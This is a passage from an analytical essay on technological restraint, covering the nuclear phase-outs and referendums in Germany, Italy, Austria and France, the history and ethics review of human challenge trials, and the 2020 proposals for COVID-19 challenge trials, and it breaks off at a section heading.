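Germany passes the first test for a case of restraint more clearly than the United States does. Its reactors already existed, and their owners had just won permission to run them into the 2030s. When the government withdrew that permission, the owners sued, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion. Germany is less clearly a case of what AI Impacts calls a resisted technological temptation, which requires concern about harms to others, because many Germans who wanted the reactors closed feared an accident near their own homes.

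### What closing the German reactors cost

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what would have happened if the reactors that closed after Fukushima had kept running. Comparing Germany before and after the closures would not answer this, because demand, fuel prices and the supply of wind and solar power were changing too. So the economists built a model of the power system from hourly data for 2010 to 2019:

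1. A machine-learning algorithm learned how much electricity each power plant produced under different conditions. These included demand, coal and gas prices, the output of renewables, and the limits of the transmission lines.
2. The economists used it to predict each plant's hourly output twice, once with the actual closures and once with the reactors still running.
3. They attributed the difference between the two predictions to the phase-out, then worked out what it meant for costs and pollution.

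The model showed that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear electricity. Jarvis and colleagues put the social cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from deaths caused by air pollution.

Many accounts still use the higher figures from their 2019 working paper, which put the cost at $12.2 billion a year (about €11 billion at the time), according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. AI Impacts, which also relies on the working paper, gives three components: $1.6 billion in operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage, and 1,100 additional deaths a year. Subtracting the first two from the total leaves $8.8 billion for the deaths, or $8 million each. The published total is lower, so either the number of deaths or the value placed on each must have fallen. Combining the 1,100 deaths with the published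 range would therefore be a mistake.

The phase-out also had benefits, mainly less radioactive waste and a lower risk of accidents. AI Impacts values them at $0.2 billion a year, while the Washington Examiner, reporting on the same working paper, gives a figure of up to $2 billion. Even the larger figure is less than the low end of the published range of costs. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile.

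A rough calculation shows by how much. If *n* reactors each have a yearly chance *p* of a major accident that would cost *L*, the expected loss per year is

*n* · *p* · *L*

Commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, with two accidents on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima, so *p* is about 1 in 10,000. If an accident costs €500 billion, more than twice the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima, the expected loss for the ten German reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017 is 10 × 0.0001 × €500 billion = €0.5 billion a year. Accidents would have to be 6 to 16 times as likely, or as expensive, for the expected loss to match the published cost of the closures. Two accidents are a poor basis for estimating a probability, though, and some people would pay a lot to avoid even a small chance of having to abandon a region permanently.

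A better defence of the phase-out is that renewables replaced the reactors. *External costs of electricity generation in 27 European countries from 2010–2030* describes Germany as largely replacing its lost nuclear and coal capacity with renewable sources. This is compatible with the model's results. Coal burning fell as wind and solar power grew, but it would have fallen faster if Germany had added the same turbines and panels while keeping its reactors. The dispute is about whether Germany would have built as many turbines and panels if it had kept the reactors. Deschenes says the estimate allows for renewable investment that the phase-out accelerated. But the Greens had promoted renewables and the end of nuclear power together for decades, and no model of power plants can show how much support one policy would have had without the other.

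Estimates of the additional carbon dioxide also vary. At $50 a tonne, the working paper's $1.8 billion in climate damage corresponds to 36 million tonnes a year. *Nuclear phase-out* cites a simulation by Knopf and colleagues in which closing all the reactors in 2015, instead of 2020 or 2022, added 64 million tonnes in total, or roughly 9 to 13 million for each year of earlier closure. The simulated power system always meets demand at the lowest cost, so it can adjust more smoothly than a real one. The pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet (2026) claims a much larger total of 950 million additional tonnes, as well as 24,000 premature deaths, by March 2026. It assumes that fossil fuels replaced almost all of the lost electricity, which allows for little of the imported electricity that Jarvis and colleagues found.

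In a 2015 survey that Deschenes cites, 81 percent of Germans supported the phase-out. He suggests that they remembered Chernobyl, whereas nobody can trace a particular death from lung disease to a particular coal plant.

### Italy's two referendums

In November 1987, a year and a half after Chernobyl, Italians voted in a referendum on three questions about nuclear power, none of which was whether Italy should have it. This kind of referendum can only repeal all or part of an existing law, and it counts only if more than half the electorate votes.

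| What voters could repeal in 1987 | Share voting to repeal |
|---|---|
| The state's power to choose a site for a plant when local authorities would not | 81% |
| Payments to towns that hosted nuclear or coal plants | 80% |
| Permission for the national electricity company to take part in nuclear projects abroad | 72% |

Turnout was 65 percent. The results made new plants harder to site but did not require anyone to close an old one. But politicians treated the results as a rejection of nuclear power as a whole. The government stopped building two reactors at Montalto di Castro, north of Rome, and by 1990 it had permanently closed all four existing plants. One of these had not run since 1978, and together they had supplied less than 5 percent of the country's electricity, so Italy gave up much less by closing them than Germany did by closing its own.

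Silvio Berlusconi's government, elected in 2008, wanted to build new reactors and called the earlier decision a mistake that had cost more than €50 billion. That figure comes from a government that was trying to justify its own programme. AI Impacts converts it to €1.8 billion a year, although €50 billion spread over the 21 years from 1987 to 2008 would be about €2.4 billion a year.

Opponents had already arranged another referendum when the Fukushima accident happened. The government suspended its plans and tried to cancel the vote by repealing its own law, but Italy's highest court of appeal let the vote go ahead on the revised text. In June 2011, 94 percent of voters opposed the nuclear programme, on a turnout of 55 percent. The 94 percent figure exaggerates how united Italians were, because supporters had a good reason to stay at home and hope that turnout would fall below the required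 half. The ballot also included questions about water privatisation and a law that helped Berlusconi avoid court hearings, which drew people who simply wanted to vote against him. Still, about half of eligible voters voted against nuclear power.

Parliament has now started to reverse the decision. The lower house passed a bill in June 2026 by 155 votes to 86, and the Senate gave final approval on 23 September by 81 to 51. As of the next day, the law still needed the president's signature and official publication, according to Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026). The law gives the government 12 months to write decrees on licensing, safety, waste and dismantling plants, but it does not authorise any reactor or choose any site. The energy minister, Gilberto Pichetto Fratin, expects to finish the decrees by the end of 2026 and to see the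 first plants around 2033 or 2034, according to myportal.gr's *Η Ιταλία επιστρέφει στην πυρηνική ενέργεια*.

That timetable looks optimistic. The *Los Angeles Times* article "40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy" (2026) reports that the government favours small modular reactors, whose designs are largely unproven, and that Italy still has no permanent store for the waste from its old plants. Opponents could also collect 500,000 signatures and try to force a third referendum. Pichetto Fratin says the plan isn't a return to the past, which presumably helps him argue that voters rejected a different technology.

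Italians have kept using nuclear electricity, and they import a lot of it from neighbouring countries, especially France. The referendums therefore partly moved production and its risks abroad.

### Austria's finished reactor

Austria went further than Italy by refusing to start a plant it had already built. By 1978 the reactor at Zwentendorf, on the Danube west of Vienna, was ready for fuel. The chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, supported it but faced growing protests and disagreement between the parties, so he called a referendum for 5 November. Turnout was 64 percent, and 50.5 percent voted against opening the plant, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes out of about 3.2 million.

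Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, and this probably decided the result, because some conservatives who did not oppose the reactor voted against it in the hope of removing him. He stayed in office and won the next election. In December parliament unanimously banned the use of nuclear fission to generate electricity, and in 1999 it added the ban to the constitution. Utilities built a coal plant a few kilometres from Zwentendorf to replace the lost capacity.

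Austrians were almost evenly split when they rejected nuclear power, but their decision became one of the most stable in Europe. Chernobyl persuaded many of them that they had chosen correctly. Hydropower also supplies most of the country's electricity. Because no commercial reactor ever ran there, Austria had no nuclear industry whose workers and suppliers could campaign to reverse the decision.

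### The Messmer plan

French voters had no comparable opportunity to stop nuclear power. On 6 March 1974 the prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced on television that the country would order 13 large reactors within two years and many more after that. (AI Impacts calls this the "Messner Plan".) The government had relied on a commission of officials, engineers and industrialists, and it did not ask parliament to vote because no law required it to. The state-owned company Électricité de France (EDF) would order and run the plants and could borrow the money for them, and ministers could license each plant by decree.

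EDF connected 58 reactors to the grid between 1977 and 1999, mostly in large batches of the same design. By the time the National Assembly voted on the programme in October 1981, dozens of them were running or under construction. Rejecting the programme at that point would have meant abandoning a large part of the country's future electricity supply, whereas in 1974 it would have required only a decision not to build.

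Thousands of French scientists signed an appeal against the plan in 1975. Two years later, tens of thousands of people marched on the site of an experimental reactor at Creys-Malville, near Lyon, where a police grenade killed a young teacher. But French protesters had fewer ways to influence decisions than German protesters did. In Germany, state governments licensed reactors, so a movement could win in one state without winning nationally. German courts also sometimes suspended construction for years, while French courts rarely intervened. France usually elects its parliament in single-member districts over two rounds, which makes it very hard for a small party to win seats without help from a larger one. The Communists and the largest trade union supported nuclear power, so opponents had few allies on the left.

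France may also have had more to gain from nuclear power. It had little oil or gas, and its coal industry was shrinking, while West Germany had a lot of coal and powerful mining unions. A West German politician who opposed reactors could offer voters domestic coal instead, although it was dirty.

Protesters still won at Plogoff, a village near the western tip of Brittany, where EDF wanted to build four reactors. The law required a public inquiry in which residents could read the plans and comment. When it opened in January 1980, local mayors refused to take part and burned the documents. The authorities used vans as temporary town halls, and for six weeks residents fought the riot police who guarded them. More than 100,000 people attended a rally that May. François Mitterrand, the Socialist presidential candidate, promised to cancel the project and did so soon after his election in 1981.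 He also froze work at several other sites, but let most of it resume after the vote in October.

The protest at Plogoff was as local as the one at Wyhl and arguably more united, but it did not lead to a national phase-out. Its success depended on a presidential candidate who wanted Breton votes and could give up one site without losing much.

The programme cut France's dependence on oil and gave it electricity with very low emissions. It also left the country dependent on a few similar reactor designs. In 2022, EDF found corrosion cracks in the pipes of several reactors and had to check others like them. With maintenance also behind schedule, about half the fleet was offline at times, and France imported more electricity than it exported for the first time in over forty years.

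### Changing opinion and repealed laws

Public support for nuclear power fell sharply after the Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents. In West Germany, opposition to new reactors rose from a little under half of those surveyed before Chernobyl to roughly four-fifths afterwards. After Fukushima, a Gallup International survey in 47 countries found that support for nuclear power had dropped from 57 to 49 percent overall, and from 62 to 39 percent in Japan. The survey's pre-accident figures depend on memory, because pollsters asked people after the accident what they had thought before it. French support also fell after Chernobyl, but EDF finished the reactors it was building.

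These shifts have since reversed in many places. When Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023, 59 percent of respondents in a poll for the broadcaster ARD thought the decision was wrong. A 2025 survey for the price-comparison company Verivox found that about 55 percent favoured a return to nuclear power. The Los Angeles Times reports that support in Italy for what pollsters called next-generation plants was similar in June 2026, and was highest among people too young to remember Chernobyl. High energy prices after the invasion of Ukraine and concern about the climate probably explain much of the change. People who support reactors in general may still oppose one when a government proposes to build it near them.

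Several governments have followed:

| Country | Decision against nuclear power | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1978 referendum | The prohibition is still in force |
| Sweden | 1980 referendum, after which parliament planned to close every reactor by 2010 | In 2010 parliament allowed replacements; six reactors still run |
| Italy | 1987 and 2011 referendums | Parliament passed a law in 2026 to prepare for new reactors |
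| Germany | 2002 and 2011 laws | The last reactors closed in 2023 |
| Belgium | 2003 law to close every reactor by 2025 | Parliament repealed the law in May 2025 |
| Switzerland | 2017 referendum, which banned new reactors | The government proposed lifting the ban in 2025 |

A direct vote seems harder to undo than an ordinary law. Merkel extended the reactor lifetimes set by Germany's first phase-out law eight years after it passed, while Italian politicians who wanted reactors waited a generation for a second referendum and lost that too. Italy's constitutional court has held that parliament can't restore what voters have just repealed unless circumstances change. But Sweden's politicians ignored much of what their voters asked for. Every option on the 1980 ballot would eventually have ended nuclear power, but ten of the country's twelve reactors were still running in 2010, largely because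 replacing them would have been expensive.

Voting rules can also keep a restraint in place after most voters have turned against it. Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025 and held a referendum in August on restarting it. About 74 percent voted in favour, but the measure failed because the yes votes came to less than the required quarter of the electorate.

Reactors stay closed after the laws that shut them are repealed. Belgium repealed its phase-out law after three of its seven reactors had shut. Two more closed later that year, and the other two had already obtained extensions to 2035. If Pichetto Fratin's timetable holds, Italy will have gone at least 43 years without a reactor, even though parliament needed only a few months to pass the new law. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, has called Germany's nuclear exit a mistake, but his coalition partners, the Social Democrats, oppose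 a return. The companies have also been dismantling the German plants, so each year a future government would have less to restart.

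## How ethics review came to govern deliberate infection of volunteers

Italians and Austrians voted on nuclear power, but voters have had little direct say over human challenge trials. Committees approve or refuse each trial separately. Many of the rules they apply respond to medical scandals, only some of which involved deliberate infection.

### From Walter Reed to the Belmont Report

Doctors infected people on purpose long before anyone reviewed such work. In 1796 Edward Jenner inoculated an eight-year-old boy with cowpox and then with smallpox, to show that the first protected him against the second. Physicians in the 1800s experimented on themselves and colleagues, but also on children, prisoners and hospital patients. According to AI Impacts, deaths in these studies often caused a backlash from the public and the profession. A norm of some kind already existed, but people mostly enforced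 it after somebody had died.

In 1900 Walter Reed, a US Army doctor studying yellow fever in Cuba, asked volunteers to sign a contract acknowledging that the disease could endanger their lives. He paid them $100 in gold, and another $100 if they fell ill. The contract also claimed that nobody staying on the island could avoid infection, which made volunteering look less risky than it was.

AI Impacts seems to merge two sets of experiments when it writes that four participants died in Reed's study and that public outcry ended it. Jesse Lazear, a doctor on Reed's team, died before Reed introduced the contracts. HIC-Vac, an international network of challenge-trial researchers, says the mosquito that infected him may have bitten him by accident or with his consent. The other three deaths came in later experiments in which doctors in Havana tried to immunise people by giving them mild cases. The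 death of one of the three, an American nurse named Clara Maass, helped turn the public against the work.

During the Second World War, German doctors infected concentration camp prisoners with malaria and typhus. In 1947 the American judges who tried them at Nuremberg set out the ten principles for experiments on people that are now called the Nuremberg Code. The first is that the subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential". The code allows researchers to infect volunteers if the likely benefit justifies the risk and there is no reason to expect death or disabling injury. But nobody enforced it in the United States, where many researchers thought it was meant for Nazis.

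Researchers at the Willowbrook State School in New York went ahead regardless, infecting mentally disabled children with hepatitis from the mid-1950s until about 1970. Parents signed consent forms, but for a time the school had places only in the research unit, so refusing could mean having nowhere to send a child. Saul Krugman, who led the studies, argued that nearly every child at Willowbrook would catch hepatitis anyway and that his unit gave them better care. Reed had used the same argument in his contract, but these children could not consent. The studies helped to distinguish hepatitis A from hepatitis B and to show that a vaccine was possible.

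The scandal that did most to change the law was a study of men who already had syphilis. In July 1972 the Associated Press revealed that the US Public Health Service had spent forty years observing the untreated disease in about 400 Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. Officials told the men they were being treated for "bad blood" and withheld penicillin even after it became the standard cure in the 1940s. Tuskegee was not a challenge trial, because officials did not infect the men. Researchers in modern challenge trials also tell volunteers what they are being given and treat them when they fall ill.

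Opponents of challenge trials still often cite Tuskegee, according to Korzekwa in AI Impacts' summary of its case studies. He is unsure how much the scandal shaped their views and how much they cite it because a memorable event is useful in an argument. The scandal does explain why some people, especially Black Americans, distrust assurances from medical researchers. But Willowbrook and a 1940s study in Guatemala are more relevant precedents. In Guatemala, the same Public Health Service exposed about 1,300 prisoners, soldiers, psychiatric patients and sex workers to sexually transmitted diseases without their consent. The Guatemala study became public only in 2010, long after Congress had written the rules.

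AI Impacts says the National Research Act, which Congress passed in 1974, created institutional review boards, but since 1966 the Public Health Service had already required committees to review the research on people that it funded. The act gave this requirement a basis in law. It also set up the commission that published the Belmont Report in 1979. According to the report, researchers should obtain informed consent, weigh risks against benefits, and avoid choosing subjects just because they are poor, confined or easy to manipulate. Willowbrook would have failed at least the requirements on consent and the choice of subjects.

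The Belmont Report neither forbids deliberate infection nor sets a maximum risk. *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)* (Nord‐Bronzyk, Young and colleagues, 2026) notes that the report lets the expected benefit to society outweigh the risk to the subject. A review board therefore has to judge how much risk is too much.

### How researchers run a challenge trial today

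The details vary by country and disease, but a team that wants to test a vaccine this way usually has to take the following steps, some of which overlap.

1. **Choose a strain.** According to WHO, it can be close to the natural organism, weakened, or genetically modified. Researchers have traditionally picked mild diseases, or ones that a "rescue" treatment reliably cures before they become dangerous, as *Mixed-methods study assessing the acceptability and feasibility of Human Challenge Studies* explains.
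2. **Manufacture it.** The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the strain as a biological product, much like a vaccine. Imperial College London's *How can we manufacture the safest possible challenge agents* (2022) says the agency wants evidence of its safety, purity and potency, and a detailed record of where it came from. Australia's medicines regulator does not treat such strains as medicines at all.
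3. **Obtain approval.** An ethics review board examines the plan, the consent form and the payment. A medicines regulator usually has to authorise the use of any experimental vaccine, even in a country where it does not regulate the strain.
4. **Screen the volunteers.** Doctors look for heart problems, pregnancy and anything else that would make the infection more dangerous. Some teams test whether volunteers have understood the plan, and some exclude people who handle food for a living.
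5. **Find the dose.** The team gives a few people a small amount of the pathogen and increases it in later groups until enough of them become infected without becoming seriously ill.
6. **Vaccinate, then expose.** Some volunteers receive the vaccine and others a placebo. Once the vaccine has had time to work, the team exposes both groups.
7. **Isolate and treat.** If the disease can spread from person to person, volunteers stay in a closed unit. Medical Xpress (2023) describes one with 24-hour medical care, where staff quite often give intravenous fluids in studies of diarrhoea and have occasionally sent a volunteer to hospital.

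*An oropharyngeal gonorrhoea controlled human infection model*, published by Australian researchers in November 2025, sets out a plan for infecting volunteers' throats with gonorrhoea. Before anyone changes the dose, a safety committee must review the results and recommend the change, and a steering committee must then approve it. The researchers also consulted the FDA, although Australian law did not require them to make the strain to the standard for medicines.

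Volunteers often receive several thousand dollars for a stay of a few weeks. Boards worry that a large payment could tempt people to ignore the risks or hide a medical condition. Paying very little is also a problem, because volunteers give up weeks of their time to benefit others. Reed's bonus for falling ill would probably trouble a modern board, though some ethicists now argue that payment should rise with risk, as it does in dangerous jobs.

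### Cholera, typhoid and Zika

Researchers calculate a vaccine's efficacy as

1 − (share of vaccinated people who fall ill / share of unvaccinated people who fall ill)

In the trial behind Vaxchora, a cholera vaccine that the FDA approved in 2016, volunteers drank live cholera bacteria. Of the 66 who had received a placebo, 39 (59 percent) developed moderate or severe diarrhoea, compared with 2 of the 35 (about 6 percent) who were exposed ten days after vaccination. The vaccine's efficacy was therefore about 90 percent at ten days, and it was about 80 percent in another group exposed after three months.

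An ordinary trial among American travellers would have been almost impossible. If one unvaccinated traveller in 10,000 caught cholera, researchers would have needed 390,000 people in the placebo group to see the same 39 cases. *An analysis of controlled human infection studies registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Toomey, Adams-Phipps and colleagues, 2025) found that challenge trials averaged 55 volunteers, compared with 1,262 for all trials of treatments and vaccines on the registry.

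The typhoid vaccine Typbar-TCV was tested in a challenge trial and later in ordinary trials, so the results can be compared. At Oxford, 24 of 31 unvaccinated volunteers developed typhoid after swallowing the bacteria, compared with 13 of 37 vaccinated volunteers, an efficacy of 55 percent. Those counts included people who had bacteria in their blood but never had a fever. When the researchers counted only people with a fever followed by a positive blood test, efficacy was 87 percent. The later trials, among children in Nepal, Malawi and Bangladesh, found roughly 80 percent. The challenge trial was therefore informative, but its result depended heavily on how the researchers defined typhoid.

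Around the end of 2017, within months of the Oxford results, the World Health Organization prequalified Typbar-TCV, allowing United Nations agencies to buy it. The Oxford Vaccine Group, which ran the typhoid trial, reports that health services have used about 60 million doses of typhoid vaccine since 2022.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepts that a challenge trial may be the only feasible way to measure efficacy before approving a vaccine. But the EMA's *Guideline on clinical evaluation of vaccines* lists several weaknesses of such trials. The strain may be weaker than the natural one, and the dose may be unrealistic. Volunteers are usually healthy adults under 50, who may respond differently from children or the elderly. Doctors also often treat volunteers at the first symptom, so the trial may not show whether the vaccine prevents serious disease. Apart from any ethical concerns,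 these weaknesses are reasons to run fewer challenge trials or to rely on them less.

Zika shows how a refusal can be temporary. The mosquito-borne virus can cause severe brain damage in unborn children. In 2017 an expert panel advising American government researchers said that a challenge trial could be ethical in principle but would be premature. Volunteers might infect sexual partners who had not consented, and an ordinary trial still seemed possible because the epidemic was recent. The epidemic then faded, leaving too few cases for an ordinary trial.

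Anna Durbin of Johns Hopkins University later ran a challenge study with 28 women, and her team reported the results in 2023. The researchers tested the women for pregnancy several times beforehand and advised them to use birth control for at least two months afterwards. They gave 20 women one of two strains of the virus and 8 a placebo. All 20 became infected, 95 percent had a rash and 65 percent had joint pain. Durbin estimates that a vaccine efficacy trial could now need as few as 50 to 100 people.

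The panel's advice worked much like a moratorium. Researchers could answer its objections with a safer design, and the objections weakened as circumstances changed. It is hard to say how much harm the delay did. The drug company Sanofi dropped its Zika vaccine later in 2017, as the epidemic waned and American government funding shrank. An earlier trial might have kept more vaccines in development, or it might have tested products that no company wanted to finish.

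### Hundreds of trials and no recorded deaths

In *A Systematic Review of Human Challenge Trials, Designs, and Safety* (2022), Adams-Phipps, Toomey and colleagues searched for every challenge trial published between 1980 and 2021. They found 308 studies with 15,046 volunteers, 24 of whom had a serious adverse event related to the infection. This category covers deaths, hospital stays, lasting disability and other important medical problems, but nobody died. The table leaves out 24 studies in which researchers infected the same people again, which account for one of the serious events.

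| Decade | Studies | Volunteers exposed | Volunteers with a reported serious adverse event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 31 | 1,761 | 6 |
| 1990s | 68 | 4,181 | 1 |
| 2000s | 57 | 2,907 | 1 |
| 2010s | 106 | 4,789 | 13 |
| 2020–21 | 22 | 990 | 2 |
| Total | 284 | 14,628 | 23 |

Korzekwa says there were "at least 60" challenge trials between 1970 and 2018, which is literally true but far too low. He may have misread *Experimental infection of human volunteers* (Roestenberg, Hoogerwerf and colleagues, 2018), a review that reports about 60 studies in the 1970s alone and more than 120 in the 2010s. He is still right that challenge trials are uncommon. They enrolled 15,046 volunteers over four decades, less than half as many as Pfizer's main COVID-19 vaccine trial.

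The safety record is good, but less certain than the totals suggest. Of the 284 studies in the table, 97 gave no data on serious adverse events. If these had the same rate as the others, there would have been about 11 more:

(14,628 − 10,016) × 23 / 10,016 ≈ 11

The 10,016 volunteers include only those in studies that reported such data. The other studies could have been safer or more dangerous. 1Day Sooner, a group that campaigns for challenge trials, funded the review and employed several of its authors. Toomey and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the review, later compared 46 entries on the American trial registry with the corresponding papers and found a discrepancy in 40 percent of the comparisons they could make. Five serious adverse events appeared on the registry but not in any paper, although infection may not have caused all of them.

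Not all the infections were mild. In studies that graded symptoms, between 5.6 and 15.8 percent of volunteers had at least one "severe" symptom, which usually means very unpleasant but not life-threatening. Two of the 24 serious events were inflammation of the heart muscle, and another was a weakened heart after influenza. Adams-Phipps and colleagues found no permanent damage, but few trials follow people for years. *Symptoms and adverse events in controlled human infection models* (Götz, Luga and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, in which four people stayed infected despite repeated treatment. Three of them later recovered without further drugs.

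### Blame for harm, no credit for benefit

AI Impacts thinks review boards are too cautious because they expect blame for harm but no credit for benefits. When a trial leads to a vaccine, the researchers and their university get the credit, and when a board refuses a trial that would have saved lives, nobody blames it for the deaths. Critics give the same explanation for the caution of American nuclear regulators.

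We can write this down as a simple model. Let *p* be the chance that a trial seriously harms someone, *b* the blame the board would then receive, and *c* the credit it would receive if all went well. For the board, approval is worth

(1 − *p*) · *c* − *p* · *b*

and refusal is worth nothing. If *c* is a hundredth of *b*, the board approves only trials with less than about a 1 percent chance of serious harm. If *c* is zero, it refuses everything that carries any risk at all. The number of lives a vaccine could save does not appear in the formula.

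Boards have approved hundreds of challenge trials, so this explanation must be incomplete. Their members may care about medical progress, and those at universities are often colleagues of the researchers. AI Impacts also notes that some boards are businesses that charge researchers for reviews, and a business that refused too often would presumably lose customers. But it says boards are largely free from outside pressure, since they don't have to justify their decisions and researchers can't appeal. Government audits mostly encourage boards to demand more paperwork.

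The safety record is some evidence that ethics boards have been too cautious. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues cite estimates that 0.03 to 0.5 percent of living organ donors die from donating. At the lowest rate, four or five of the 15,046 challenge volunteers would have died, but none did. Society lets healthy people take a larger risk to help one patient than boards have usually let them take to help test a vaccine for thousands. The comparison is imperfect, because a donor's kidney almost certainly helps somebody, while most experimental vaccines fail.

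Götz and colleagues, most of whom work for Germany's vaccine regulator, also think that ethics approval favours low-risk trials. They say boards contradict themselves by requiring a trial to make people ill enough to predict how a vaccine would perform against the natural disease, while doing them no harm. Because there is no agreed definition of acceptable risk, boards may reach inconsistent decisions on similar trials.

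Scientists, as well as boards, have objected to challenge trials. Akst reports in *A Challenge Trial for COVID-19 Would Not Be the First* that when Matthew Memoli, a researcher at the US National Institutes of Health, planned to infect volunteers with the 2009 pandemic influenza, scientists disagreed about whether this was ethical or necessary. He eventually went ahead. Toomey and colleagues suggest that a lack of steady funding and doubts about how well results apply to other people may also have limited the number of trials. To test AI Impacts' argument properly, we would need to know which trials boards refused and which ones researchers never proposed because they expected a refusal, and lists of published trials include neither.

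There is also a good case for cautious boards. Researchers gain publications and companies gain time, while the volunteers bear the risk and usually get no medical benefit. At Willowbrook, nobody with the power to stop the study had a strong reason to do so. A board that fears blame more than it values discoveries helps offset the influence of researchers who value discoveries a great deal. But we can't tell from these incentives alone whether boards are too cautious.

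A single death could also set back research well beyond the trial in which it happened. In 1999 an 18-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene therapy study at the University of Pennsylvania, and the field took years to recover. After a similar death in a challenge trial, boards might stop approving even the safe ones. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues report that some ethicists would limit research to minimal risk to protect public trust, while others reply that this would restrict research too much and might not protect trust.

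Whatever their motives, boards have mostly affected which diseases researchers use. Malaria, influenza and the common cold account for 161 of the 284 studies in the table. All three are usually mild or treatable in healthy young adults under supervision. Adams-Phipps and colleagues found that malaria trials increased sharply in the 2010s, while influenza and common cold trials declined somewhat as several research programmes on colds ended. Trials with new or incurable diseases remain much more controversial, as they were when COVID-19 appeared. Ethics review may add some months of work for a malaria vaccine, but it matters far more in a new epidemic, when there is no cure yet and a delay of months can lead to many deaths.

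### Riskier diseases and more vulnerable volunteers

Recent discussion has been about how far boards should go beyond these familiar diseases. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues describe three approaches without choosing between them. A board could compare a trial's risks with others that society accepts, such as those of organ donation, consult the community where the trial would take place, or set no maximum and allow any risk that the benefits justify and volunteers understand. The ethicist David Resnik has proposed a limit of a 1 percent chance of death or other serious harm. At that limit, a trial with 100 volunteers would have one such case on average, much more than boards have accepted so far.

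The manufacturing rules are also under review. In October 2025 researchers, companies and regulators held a workshop on challenge trials of influenza, the common respiratory virus RSV, and the gut bacterium *C. difficile*. The programme, IABS's *Refining the Regulatory Context of Controlled Human Infection Models* (2025), included the question of whether it is ethical to refuse a trial because its manufacturing records fall slightly short of the standard. The question implies that refusing a trial needs justification, as running one already does. *Refining the regulatory and ethics context of controlled human infection models* (Cnossen, Hensen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a meeting about these issues.

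Researchers also want volunteers who resemble the people a vaccine is for. *Acceptability of advanced Controlled Human Infection Models* (August 2026) reports that researchers have already run trials in Malawi and Kenya and exposed older people in Liverpool to pneumococcus, a common cause of pneumonia. They are also developing trials with people who have HIV. Such trials would address one of the EMA's objections, because a vaccine that protects a healthy 25-year-old may not protect someone with a damaged immune system. But those volunteers are more likely to become seriously ill.

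Trials in poorer countries raise a similar problem. Testing a malaria vaccine where malaria is common makes the results more relevant, and the local population has the most to gain from them. But Nazziwa, Neema and colleagues (2026), who interviewed researchers, ethicists and regulators in Uganda for *… Infections are not confined in labs…*, point out that people there may be poor and have limited access to health care. A payment that compensates a student in Oxford for lost time might be more than a Ugandan farmer earns in months. The trial might also offer him the best medical care he has ever had, so a board would have to decide whether he was free to refuse.

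## Challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines

In early 2020 there was no vaccine for COVID-19 and no proven treatment. A challenge trial would have meant infecting healthy people with a new and sometimes deadly virus. Researchers in Britain eventually infected volunteers in March 2021, after regulators had authorised several vaccines on the basis of ordinary trials. Some people think the delay led to hundreds of thousands of deaths, but judging by the dates, the number was probably much smaller.

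### The March 2020 proposal

Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith (2020), in *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure*, proposed to replace phase 3, the last and largest stage of ordinary vaccine testing. Their plan had three parts:

1. **Find a dose.** Researchers would look for a dose that infected most volunteers without making them more seriously ill than people who caught the virus naturally.
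2. **Test the vaccine.** About 100 healthy people aged 20 to 45 would receive the vaccine or a placebo, and then the virus. Researchers would compare how much virus each group carried, how soon symptoms began, or how many became infected.
3. **Check its safety.** If the vaccine worked, at least 3,000 other people would receive it, including elderly and sick people. Nobody would infect them deliberately.

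As in the cholera trial, about 100 volunteers could be enough because researchers would expose all of them. Eyal and colleagues expected to save several months, and they did not ask anyone to pause ordinary trials in the meantime. Because some vaccines against related viruses had made the disease worse in animals, they proposed exposing volunteers in small groups and stopping at the first strong sign of this, before thousands of people had received a harmful vaccine.

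The risk to each volunteer was low but uncertain. Rosenheck (2022), in *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*, reports that by the end of March, Chinese data put the death rate among infected young people at about 0.03 percent. If 100 such volunteers all became infected, the chance of at least one death would be

1 − (1 − 0.0003)^100 ≈ 0.03

or 3 percent. By the time British researchers submitted their plan, better data and stricter selection had reduced the estimated risk to 1 in 250,000 per volunteer, or 1 in 2,500 for a group of 100.

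Eyal and colleagues argued that taking part might make volunteers safer, because many would catch the virus anyway and in the trial they would have constant monitoring and guaranteed care. But this applies only to volunteers who would otherwise have been infected before a vaccine reached them, and the faster a trial produced a vaccine, the fewer such volunteers there would be.

### Eight criteria and 38,000 volunteers

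In May 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance for anyone planning or reviewing such a trial. Williams, Craig and colleagues (2022), in *Ethics review of COVID-19 human challenge studies*, summarise its eight criteria:

1. The study must have a strong scientific justification.
2. Its expected benefits must outweigh its risks, especially when compared with other ways of getting the same information.
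3. Researchers should consult the public, experts and policymakers.
4. Researchers, funders, policymakers and regulators should coordinate closely.
5. The study should take place where the scientific, medical and ethical standards are highest.
6. Researchers should choose volunteers in a way that limits risk.
7. A specialised independent committee should review the plan.
8. Volunteers must give rigorous informed consent.

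According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *How ethically challenging are challenge trials*, the guidance neither endorsed nor rejected challenge trials for COVID-19. Under the second criterion, a trial that was justified when ordinary testing looked slow could become unjustified if ordinary testing sped up.

People began volunteering before there was any trial to join. The campaign group 1Day Sooner registered 38,000 volunteers in 166 countries. Many would presumably have failed the medical screening, but trials needed perhaps a few hundred people, so recruitment was unlikely to be the obstacle. In October 2020 the group published an open letter to the British authorities with more than 100 signatories, including 15 Nobel laureates, according to *Leishmaniac Quest for Developing a Novel Vaccine Platform*.

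### How ordinary trials finished first

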